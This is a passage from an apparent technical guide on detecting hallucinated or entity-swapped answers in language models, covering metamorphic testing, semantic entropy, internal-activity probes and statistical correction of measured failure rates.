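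An overall similarity score can also miss a reverted answer, because "Who wrote *Jane Eyre*?" and "Who wrote *Wuthering Heights*?" are very similar questions. It is safer to have the judge compare the entity, what the user wants to know about it, and any conditions. Checking the conditions might also catch the advice to walk to a car wash when the user needs to bring the car.

A short rubric helps judges agree on what counts as off topic. This one is for the question about Java's main exports, in which "Java" replaced "Sumatra".

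| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | The reply answers the question about the right entity, even if the answer is wrong | "Java mainly exports diamonds." |
| Partly on topic | It concerns the right entity but doesn't answer the question | "Java is Indonesia's most populous island." |
| Entity error | It answers the same question about another entity | "Sumatra exports palm oil, rubber and coffee." |
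| Off topic | It answers a different question about something else | "In Java, a module exports packages." |
| No answer | It declines or asks for clarification | "Do you mean the island or the programming language?" |

#### Labels that can overlap

Some replies need more than one label. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had three judge models answer separate yes-or-no questions about each reply and took the majority answer. A reply is *flagged* if it points out that a word is out of place, *corrected* if it still gives the right answer, and *derailed* if it becomes incoherent or repetitive or fixates on the odd word.

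The benchmark replaces words in the model's own reply, not in the prompt. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program changed it to a word such as "scarf" before the model continued. Across 19 open models, 62% to 97% of replies were derailed, 1% to 46% were flagged and 12% to 48% were corrected. We can learn little about entity replacement from these rates, because the program kept damaging the reply as the model wrote it.

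The labels are still useful. Suppose a model is asked about the 1947 novel *Jane Eyre* and replies that the date must be wrong and that Charlotte Brontë's novel came out in 1847. That reply is flagged and corrected. If the model then spends three paragraphs on how the mistake might have happened, the reply is also derailed. A model can flag a problem without correctly identifying its cause. When the program changed "the" to "doormat" in a reply about the English alphabet, one Qwen model suggested that the user had made a typing error.

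### Comparing replies that should be related

Two replies can reveal an error even if nobody knows the right answer to either question. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an input relation that implies an output relation. For two prompts, this is:

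*Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))*

Here x₁ and x₂ are the prompts, and f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the replies. If the input relation Rᵢ holds between the prompts, the output relation Rₒ should hold between the replies. For instance, replacing a drug's name with another name for the same drug shouldn't change the explanation of how the drug works.

Three output relations cover most entity replacements:

| What should happen | Example of a replacement | How to check |
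|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | "Paracetamol" becomes "acetaminophen" | Look for any difference in meaning |
| Only the entity changes | "Leeds" becomes "York" in a sentence to translate | Put "Leeds" back into the second translation and compare |
| The answer must change | *Jane Eyre* becomes *Wuthering Heights* in a question about the author | Look for identical answers |

The last check is weak because it catches a model that answers "Charlotte Brontë" twice but not one that invents an author. A more specific check catches more errors. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives an example in which exchanging two entities should reverse the relation between them if it is asymmetrical. Patrick Brontë was Emily's father, so exchanging their names in a question about how they were related should change the answer from "father" to "daughter". For Emily and Charlotte, the answer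 should remain "sister".

A broken relation shows that something is wrong, but not which reply is at fault. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a relation as a necessary condition for correctness, but both replies can satisfy it and still be wrong.

#### How many errors the relations catch

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, running about 560,000 tests. The models broke the relation in 18% of the tests overall, with rates of 12% for question answering and 32% for identifying how two entities are related. When the test exchanged two entities, the models broke the relation 80% of the time if the relationship between the entities was asymmetrical and only 6% of the time if it was symmetrical.

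The researchers then read more than 900 of these violations and judged 62% to be real errors and the rest false alarms. The most common cause of false alarms was an automatic edit that changed the input too much or too little. One edit meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms occurred because the program that compared the replies sometimes failed to recognise two ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

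The tests missed wrong answers even more often than they flagged correct ones. The first answer was wrong but the relation held in about 27% of all tests, while in another 10% the first answer was wrong and the relation was broken. The tests therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong first answers, probably because a model that gets one question wrong often makes the same mistake on a similar one.

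When Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times, 28% failed every time and 62% failed at least six times. Rerunning a failed test a few times is an easy way to check whether the failure is stable, though a stable failure can still be a false alarm caused by a bad edit.

#### MetaQA

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, apply the same idea to the answer instead of the question. Their method, MetaQA, has four steps:

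1. Get a short answer from the model.
2. Have the model write several restatements of the answer and several negations of it.
3. Ask the model, in separate prompts, whether each statement is true.
4. Give 1 point for each rejected restatement or accepted negation and half a point for each "not sure", then divide the total by the number of statements.

The method flags an answer that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose the answer is that Eliza Thornbury wrote *Starlight Reverie*, and the model writes five restatements and five negations. If it rejects three restatements, accepts two negations and is unsure about one other statement, the score is (3 + 2 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.55, so the method flags the answer.

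The researchers tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions from three collections. With GPT-4o, precision averaged 70% and recall 50%, so three in ten flagged answers were correct and the method missed half of the wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, precision was 62% and recall was 69%. Some errors came from faulty negations, such as a double negative that repeated the original claim. The checks also used about 15 times as many tokens per answer, roughly 1,600 instead of 100 for GPT-4o.

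### Asking the same question again

When a model hallucinates, its answer may change from one attempt to the next. SelfCheckGPT, which MetaQA was meant to improve on, generates several more replies to the same prompt and checks whether they support the first one. Little support suggests that the first reply contains a hallucination.

*Semantic entropy* measures how much the replies differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced it because one idea can be put in many ways. The method groups the replies by meaning, usually by putting two replies together if each implies the other. In its simplest form, it then calculates:

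*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

Here p is the share of replies in each group. Suppose a model answers the question about *Starlight Reverie* eight times. Four replies name Eliza Thornbury in different words, two name Henry Marsh, one names Anne Holt and one names John Reeve. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so:

*H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits*

H would be 0 if all eight replies named the same author and 3 if they named eight different authors. A program that compared only the wording could count the four replies about Thornbury as four different answers and overstate the disagreement.

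*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate and treats agreement among a model's answers as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy. That is reasonable on average, but Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for confabulations, their term for hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as incorrect. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the entropy is zero, just as it is for a correct answer that never varies.

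#### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this weakness. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more replies and called the error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent and varying errors. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad response above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

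Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting errors that varied between repeated answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that stayed the same. It can do worse than guessing because some correct answers vary a little, which makes them look riskier than an error that never changes.

Self-consistent errors may also make up a growing share of errors as models get larger. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Asking a different model may help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

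Tan and colleagues didn't determine what causes these errors, but one possible source is training. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied models that write out their reasoning and receive a reward if the final answer is correct. The reward also reinforces any false claims in the reasoning. The six open models tested became more likely to choose these claims in multiple-choice questions, by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false claims that training hadn't reinforced. The effect was almost as strong for claims that a model had immediately retracted. The researchers didn't check whether the models repeated the claims in ordinary replies, so the link to self-consistent errors is plausible but unproven.

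Reverted answers could easily be self-consistent too. If the wording of a question about *The Macdermots of Ballycloran* strongly suggests Charlotte Brontë, a model may name her in every reply. Repeated sampling would then show no disagreement, but searching the replies for the original answer would catch the error.

### Locating the invented name

Repeated sampling normally gives one score for a whole reply, which doesn't help much if a long biography contains a single invented employer. Other methods score each token by how improbable it was. The simplest is the negative log-likelihood:

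*score = −log p(token | preceding text)*

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1/2 scores 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 scores 4.61. A name's score is the average over its tokens. If the model that wrote the text doesn't provide its probabilities, an open model can calculate its own probabilities for the same text.

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) did this with 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Their dataset, HalluEntity, labels 18,785 pieces of text, 15% of them as hallucinated. They use "entity" for any meaningful unit, even a word like "he", so most of the pieces aren't entities in the usual sense. They compared five ways of scoring the text, and the table shows three of them, calculated with Llama 3 8B.

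| Score | What it uses | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The probability of each token | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| SAR | The same, weighted by how much the token matters to the sentence | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | Probabilities of keywords, plus uncertainty carried over from earlier words | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Likelihood was barely better than guessing. Even with Focus, more than 60% of the flagged pieces were correct. Precision and recall would probably be somewhat worse in practice, because the researchers chose the best cutoff for each score after seeing the labels. A larger model usually made little difference.

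A correct name can be improbable because many other names would also fit the sentence. Focus gave high hallucination scores to "American" and to the film title *A Bronx Tale* where both were correct. Word position also made likelihood misleading. The model was more confident about later words, although 36% of the last six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 9% of the first six. If a sentence has already placed a footballer at an invented Ukrainian club, for example, the model may give a real Ukrainian club's name a fairly high probability a few words later. Focus reduces this problem by carrying uncertainty forward, but this also raises the scores of correct words that follow an error.

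These scores can help a reader decide which names in a long reply to look up first. The names still need to be looked up, especially after an entity replacement, because a rare but correct name may appear as improbable as an invented one.

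## How to detect a bad response by changing the prompt again or reading the model's internal activity

If a model names Charlotte Brontë every time someone asks who wrote *The Macdermots of Ballycloran*, repeating the question won't expose the error, but changing the prompt again might. If the model still names her after someone obscures the title, the answer probably came from the rest of the question. Other methods look for signs of error in the model's internal activity. Nearly all of them need the model's weights, so they suit open models better than chatbots that return only text.

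### Blurring the entity

Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, introduced SHINE, which disturbs the entities in a prompt and measures how much the reply depends on them. It sorts replies into three classes:

- *Aligned:* the model has the relevant knowledge, and the reply agrees with it.
- *Misaligned:* the model has the knowledge, but the reply contradicts it.
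- *Fabricated:* the model lacks the knowledge.

A model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. SHINE obscures a name by adding random noise to its embeddings, and leaves the other words unchanged. The model then recalculates how probable each token of its old reply would have been, without writing a new reply.

1. A program finds the names and noun phrases in the prompt.
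2. It sets the amount of noise for each. Names that received more attention while the model wrote its reply get more noise, and names that the model finds improbable get less.
3. It adds the noise wherever the names occur and measures how far the model's probabilities move, using the KL divergence. It averages the largest movements and repeats the test ten times.
4. If the result is below a threshold, SHINE classifies the reply as fabricated.
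5. Otherwise, the program blurs the names again and checks whether the tokens of the reply become more or less probable. A fall indicates an aligned reply and a large enough rise a misaligned one. SelfCheckGPT decides the unclear cases.

In a correct reply about what the medicine Mucinex treats, the words "respiratory" and "sinus" depended strongly on the name. In a reply that wrongly listed fever and toothaches, blurring the name made those words more probable, presumably because the model's knowledge of Mucinex had made them less likely. In a trial with 12 replies of each class, the average KL divergence was 0.92 for aligned replies, 1.36 for misaligned ones and 0.21 for fabricated ones. If a model invents an author for *Starlight Reverie*, the author's name should likewise depend very little on the title.

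#### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

On questions about real and invented things, SHINE correctly classified 73% to 76% of aligned replies, 65% to 74% of misaligned ones and 83% to 88% of fabricated ones, depending on the model (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B). SHINE generally did better on biographies.

SHINE caught some errors that repeated sampling missed. When asked which tennis champion is Melanie Molitor's daughter, Llama 2 answered "Serena Williams" ten times out of ten, but the right answer is Martina Hingis. Llama 2's probabilities barely changed when SHINE blurred the question's entities, so SHINE classified the answer as fabricated. On the questions about real and invented things, SHINE caught 91% of Llama 2's fabricated replies, compared with 18% for SelfCheckGPT.

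SHINE's advantage over other methods was sometimes small. BSDetector, which has a model assess its own answers, came within 0.3 percentage points of SHINE's average accuracy on those questions for both Llama 3 and Mistral. The results are also dated. Lee and colleagues couldn't include Qwen2.5 7B in this part of the study because it declined so many questions about invented things that it gave few fabricated answers to detect.

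SHINE needs no training, but it needs labelled replies to set its thresholds. It wrongly classified 12% to 21% of the aligned replies to these questions as fabricated. The reduced noise for improbable names may contribute to these errors, since it makes a low score more likely even when the model knows the entity. This is a drawback when testing obscure real entities. Because "aligned" means only that a reply agrees with what the model learned, a reply that repeats a falsehood from the training data can also be classified as aligned.

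### Removing keywords in two stages

In September 2026, Tong and colleagues built a detector on their idea that a misleading keyword can pull a model away from a fact it knows. It compares the model's answer with an alternative:

*score of an answer = average log probability of its tokens, given the prompt*

*margin = score of the chosen answer − score of the alternative*

The method then works in two rounds:

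1. Calculate the margin for the full prompt.
2. Divide the prompt into two-word pieces. Blank out each piece in turn and record how far the margin moves.
3. Keep the five largest changes, and delete the most influential piece from the prompt.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the shortened prompt, again keeping the five largest changes.
5. Give the changes from both rounds, along with measurements of the model's internal activity, to a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

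Two examples show what the classifier is meant to detect. In one question, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. With the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" removed, it preferred Hawking by 0.33. In another question, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, but removing the most influential phrase, about the Canada Gairdner award, cut the margin to 0.01.

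Deleting the misleading phrase corrected the wrong answer because the rest of the prompt still contained evidence for Hawking. The right answer became uncertain because the deleted phrase was part of the evidence for it, and the remaining words favoured neither candidate. This is only a tendency, and in the experiment with blanked-out keywords, many answers stayed wrong even without the misleading keyword. If the model never learned the facts, it has no right answer to recover, and the two patterns become hard to tell apart.

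Someone testing an entity replacement can often use the answer to the original prompt as the alternative, unless the model repeated that answer.

#### How it compares with other detectors

The table shows AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, GSM8K contains school math problems, and DROP contains questions about a passage that often require some arithmetic. MiniCheck is a fact-checking program that compares answers with a source.

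| Detector | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Classifier reading one middle layer | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| MiniCheck, comparing both answers | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

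Keyword removal did best on ScientistQA among the methods that didn't use a source. MiniCheck, which used the scientists' full profiles, did better still, so a reliable source is worth using when one is available. On GSM8K, keyword removal did worse than SelfCheckGPT. Mathematical errors can build up over several steps, so removing one phrase may reveal little.

The comparison somewhat favours keyword removal, because that method learns from labelled answers and reads internal activity, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy do neither. A version that used only the internal activity, without removing keywords, still scored 0.894 on questions whose facts the model knew. Adding the effects of keyword removal raised this to 0.910. The gain was larger when the researchers trained the detector on scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings, with scores rising from 0.854 to 0.896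 for Llama and from 0.627 to 0.829 for Qwen2.5 7B. Keyword removal therefore seems most useful when a detector has to work on subjects outside its training data.

Detection performance also depends on the alternative answer. On TriviaQA, the model chose between two supplied answers, which is easier to analyse than an open reply. For GSM8K and DROP, another model wrote the alternative. In a separate test without any alternative, AUROC for Llama fell from 0.902 to 0.866 on the ScientistQA questions with known facts and from 0.919 to 0.873 on DROP, while AUROC for Qwen on DROP fell from 0.907 to 0.728.

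Tong and colleagues also found that such scores can be misleadingly high when questions about the same person appear in both the training and test data. They normally kept all questions about a person in the same set. When they divided the questions at random instead, the score of a classifier reading one middle layer rose from less than 0.77 to 0.90, probably because it had learned something about particular people and not just about errors. The score for keyword removal rose by only about 0.01. Before trusting a published score for a trained detector, it is worth checking whether the same entities appear in both sets.

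#### Four kinds of error

No detector performed best on every test, and Tong and colleagues suggest this is because answers go wrong in four ways. The examples here are invented replies to the question about *The Macdermots of Ballycloran*.

| Kind of error | Example | Detector that should suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model doesn't know the author and guesses | Repeated sampling or internal activity, or a source that supplies the fact |
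| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned that Charlotte Brontë wrote the book | Comparison with a source |
| Context distraction | The model knows that Trollope wrote it, but "1847 novel" pulls the answer towards Brontë | Keyword removal |
| Unstable inference | The model knows the author but names Trollope in some replies and Brontë in others | Repeated sampling or internal activity |

To sort errors into these kinds, the researchers tested the model on the fact separately, then had it answer the original question six more times. If the model passed the separate test but gave five or six wrong answers to the original question, they counted the error as context distraction. If it passed but gave two to four wrong answers, they counted the error as unstable inference. If it failed the separate test, they counted the error as wrong knowledge when the model firmly favored the wrong answer,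 and as a knowledge deficit otherwise.

Keyword removal did well, as expected, on the ScientistQA questions with known facts, where context distraction made up 57% of errors. But its highest score was on TriviaQA, where context distraction made up only 11% of errors, and its lowest was on GSM8K, where the share was 47%. The mix of errors is therefore a poor guide to which detector will work best. Classifying an error also requires knowing that the answer was wrong, so the four kinds of error are more useful for finding out why a detector missed an error than for choosing a detector in advance.

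### Measuring how fragile a confident answer is

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) look for errors that a model makes confidently and repeatedly. They suggest that a fact learned from many contexts should withstand a small disturbance, while an error memorised from a few examples should not. A direct but slow measure of sensitivity to such disturbances averaged 2.5 times as high for confident errors as for facts.

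Their faster method uses *gradients*. A gradient describes how changing each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of an answer.

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program finds the main entity in the answer. In a reply about who directed *Inception*, this would be "Christopher Nolan".
2. The method calculates the gradient for that entity in the model's last block of layers.
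3. It adds a little noise to the embeddings of the question and calculates the gradient again.
4. It combines the size of the original gradient with the change in direction:

*score = size of original gradient × (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients)*

Suppose the original gradient has a size of 2. If the noise barely changes its direction, giving a cosine similarity of 0.95, the score is 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1. If the similarity drops to 0.4, the score is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

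To test the gradient method on confident errors, the researchers kept only questions to which a model gave consistent answers in five attempts. For Llama 3 8B, the method's AUROC was 0.72 on TriviaQA, 0.78 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and 0.77 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.66, 0.59 and 0.71 for semantic entropy. The gradient method had the highest score in every test, though a simpler version of semantic entropy came within 0.01 of it on Natural Questions.

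The amount of noise may matter more than the researchers suggest. They describe the method as stable, with less than 2% variation, but their results for Llama 2 7B on the full SQuAD test range from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the noise level. Anyone using the method should try several noise levels on labelled examples.

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that rare facts can look like confident errors, because a model may have memorised both from a few examples. They consider these false alarms acceptable when the stakes are high. But in a test of obscure real entities, they could wrongly suggest that a model made up an unusual fact it knows. The method also depends on finding an entity in the answer, so it is poorly suited to abstract reasoning or code.

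### Features linked to swapped names and numbers

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have used to find signals for familiar and unfamiliar names, can also help detect wrong answers. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied them to Gemma 2 9B in three steps.

They first located the layers where the model's activity on wrong answers moved away from its usual activity on right ones. The gap grew about 20-fold between layers 23 and 35 of the model's 42. They then ranked the features in those layers by how strongly each favoured the wrong answer over the right one:

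*contribution = feature's activity × (push towards the wrong token − push towards the right token)*

Finally, they trained a classifier on the 100 highest-ranked features out of 131,072.

Some features were associated with a specific kind of mistake. One was active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein, and another when it confused Tolkien with Rowling or Jobs with Gates. A third was active when the model gave 1993 instead of the correct year, and a fourth when it shifted a number, such as giving a date four years too late. For each feature, at least nine of the ten examples with the strongest activity were wrong answers. But the researchers chose these four for this reason, so the rest of the 100 may be less specific.

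The model made these swaps in its answers to unaltered prompts, so the features are not direct evidence about entity replacement. But confusing Newton with Einstein resembles a reverted answer, so it would be worth testing whether the same features activate when someone replaces one scientist with the other in a prompt.

The detector was trained on HaluEval and had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out questions from it, compared with about 0.63 for both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. On TriviaQA, which it hadn't seen in training, the detector scored 0.80, only slightly above the 0.79 of HaloScope, an earlier detector that uses ordinary internal activity. The paper reports some results inconsistently, such as the accuracy on HaluEval, which is 82.8% in one place and 85.6% in another.

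Kazei found no features specific to confabulation in Qwen3-1.7B, which seems to conflict with these results. But Kazei compared wrong answers with refusals, while Chen and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones. The models also differ in size and training. Each study tested only one model in this part of its work, so it is unclear how common such features are.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

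A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and a simple one is fast enough to check each token as it appears. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each entity as supported or not. The simplest probe calculates:

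*probability that a token belongs to an invented entity = σ(w · h + b)*

Here h is the model's activity at the token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last two digits of the year in "born in 2002".

For Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, and a version trained together with small additions to the model reached 0.90. A form of semantic entropy adapted to long answers scored 0.71. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers worked less well on long ones.

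The labels contain errors, which limits what we can conclude from these scores. When the researchers planted mistakes in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The researchers also counted an entity as invented if the search found too little information to decide, so a probe trained on these labels could learn to flag obscure but real names as invented.

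*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results with small neural networks than with the simplest kind of probe. Running a probe should add little delay. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), writing a reply took about 4.3 seconds and running a probe added between 1 and 7 milliseconds.

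An early warning can also improve the rest of the reply. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used one probe to find factual claims in the output of Gemma 3 12B and another to judge whether they were invented. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, withdraw or correct it. The method also trained the model to do this better, using other probes to reward good corrections. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Putting the corrections into the reply while the model was still writing made later claims more accurate, which accounted for 35 of those percentage points. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 10 from the model inventing less to begin with. The 58% depends on generating 32 possible corrections each time and choosing the best.

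#### Probes for altered documents

If the prompt contains a document with replaced entities, the probe has to detect claims that the document doesn't support, even if they are true. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) tests such probes on a separate model that reads the text. With Gemma 2 9B as the reader, the best probe had an F1 score of 0.98 on news summaries but only 0.70 on artificial contradictions. With the larger Gemma 2 27B, the score on the contradictions was 0.84. Altered documents are probably more like the artificial contradictions, so probes may perform worse on them than on news summaries.

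### Costs and closed models

The methods differ in what they require and how much work they add.

| Method | What it needs | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | Embeddings, attention and token probabilities, plus labelled replies to set thresholds | Under 2 seconds for the alignment test, but about 60 when SelfCheckGPT has to decide | 13 billion parameters |
| Two-stage keyword removal | Token probabilities, internal activity, labelled answers and usually an alternative answer | About 74 altered prompts and 2.7 seconds per answer | 8 billion |
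| Gradient method | Gradients and an entity in the answer | Two gradient calculations per answer | 8 billion |
| HalluSAE | Internal activity, labelled answers and a sparse autoencoder for the model | About 2.3 times an ordinary reply | 9 billion |
| Probes for invented names | Internal activity and text with labelled entities | Very little after training | 70 billion |

The times come from different hardware, so they aren't directly comparable. Keyword removal can be faster if it tests only the parts of the prompt that received the most attention. This reduced the time to 1.7 seconds, while AUROC on the ScientistQA questions with known facts fell only from 0.910 to 0.906.

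Most of the tests used small open models, so there is little evidence of how well these detectors would work on the strongest current models. Probes can partly get around the lack of access to a model's internal activity, because researchers can run an open model on text that another model wrote and probe the open model instead. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model can detect invented entities in another's output. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) also studies detection across models, but only with models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters.

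For a closed model, Tong and colleagues suggest a rougher form of keyword removal that uses only the replies. Suppose a chatbot answers "Charlotte Brontë" to "Who wrote the 1847 novel *The Macdermots of Ballycloran*?" You could ask the question several times without "1847", then several times with an edit of similar length elsewhere, such as "Who authored" for "Who wrote". If removing the year often changes the answer to Trollope and the other edit doesn't, the year was probably misleading the model. The researchers haven't tested how well this works. The method takes many more queries than a single check, and it can miss a shift in the model's probabilities that is too small to change the answer.

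## How to combine the checks and estimate the true failure rate

Several imperfect checks and some careful reading can give a good estimate of how often a model fails, even though no detector is accurate enough to settle every case. The example below uses 1,000 prompt pairs and assumes that 60 of the replies to the prompts with replaced entities are bad. In a real run, you wouldn't know that number in advance.

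### One run from start to finish

1. *Remove broken replacements.* Look for accidental false premises, missing information and wrong answer keys. Do this before you see any replies, so that a result can't influence which pairs you keep. Suppose 1,000 pairs remain.
2. *Run a cheap text check on every reply*, such as a search for the original and expected answers. Suppose it catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. It then flags 48 bad replies and 94 good ones, so only 34% of its 142 flags are right.
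3. *Send the flagged replies to a second check*, such as a judge model with a reliable source. If it classifies 90% of bad replies and 90% of good ones correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check, about 43 bad and 9 good replies stay flagged.
4. *Read replies by hand*, including some that the first check didn't flag.
5. *Report the rate with its uncertainty*, along with the number of pairs you removed and why.

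| Group | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both checks | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Flagged by the first check only | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 846 | 858 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The first step matters most when failures are rare. Even after about 200 hours of preparation, 1.4% of the questions in *MemoReason* were flawed. At that rate, this run would have 14 faulty pairs, nearly a quarter of the number of bad replies.

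The 12 bad replies in the unflagged group never reach the second check, so you can find them only by reading replies from that group. Suppose you read all 142 flagged replies and find the 48 bad ones, then read 200 of the other 858 at random and find 3 more. Scaling 3 in 200 up to 858 gives about 13 bad replies in the unflagged group, for an estimated total of 61 in 1,000, or 6.1%.

With 3 bad replies in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad replies runs from 0.3% to 4.3%. The unflagged group could therefore contain from 3 to 37 bad replies, which puts the overall rate between 5.1% and 8.5%. If you had found none in the sample, the group could still have contained as many as 16. The interval covers only these 1,000 replies, and an estimate for similar prompts in general would be less certain.

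### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of the first check's flags are wrong because good replies greatly outnumber bad ones. The next table shows the results of the same check on sets with different numbers of bad replies.

| Bad replies in 1,000 | Bad replies flagged | Good replies flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 60 | 48 | 94 | 34% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

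Researchers often test detectors on sets in which half the answers are bad, so a detector can look precise in a paper but give mostly false alarms in use if bad answers are much rarer there. AUROC doesn't reveal this because it doesn't depend on the proportion of bad answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) presents a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and notes that users must choose a new threshold if their failure rate differs from the test set's.

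### Working back to the true rate

If you know how often a check makes each kind of mistake, you can estimate the failure rate from the number of flags. The flags come from bad replies that the check catches and good ones that it wrongly flags:

*share flagged = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate*

Solving for the true rate gives:

*true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)*

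For the first check, this is (0.142 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.06, or 6%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

The formula looks more precise than it is, because the catch rate and false-alarm rate are themselves estimates from replies that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty:

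*variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/g + r² c(1 − c)/b] ÷ (c − f)²*

Here p is the share flagged, n the number of replies, r the corrected rate, f the false-alarm rate and c the catch rate. The labelled set contains g good replies and b bad ones. With 100 of each, the 95% interval for r runs from 0% to about 14.5%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labelling more good replies helps most. Increasing g to 500 narrows the interval to roughly 1% to 11%.

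Reading 200 random replies and finding 12 bad ones would put the failure rate at about 3% to 9%, without any detector. Lee and colleagues work out when this is the better use of people's time. If a judge is right about 90% of both good and bad replies, the corrected estimate is more precise than human reading alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 6%, the judge would have to be right more than about 95% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, was accurate enough.

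The correction is more useful when you already have the labels or need to track a rate over time. It still works if failures become more or less common, provided the check's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects results for 65,704 pairs of review comments using only 164 labelled pairs. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs that were different, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The paper's intervals include this uncertainty, but calculating them required assuming that the judge's error rates were the same for all the pairs.

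Too few labels can produce a negative corrected rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the labelled sample contained only three items that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine human labels with a judge's verdicts. It takes the share of all replies that the judge flags, then corrects it by adding the human rate minus the judge's rate in a sample that people have also labelled. If the judge flags 14.2% of all replies, and in the sample people find 6% bad while the judge flags 15%, the estimate is 14.2 + (6 − 15) = 5.2%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a refined version of this method gave steadier estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was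 poor. But the labelled replies have to be a random sample of the ones you are measuring, because the method is biased if bad replies are more common in one set than the other.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

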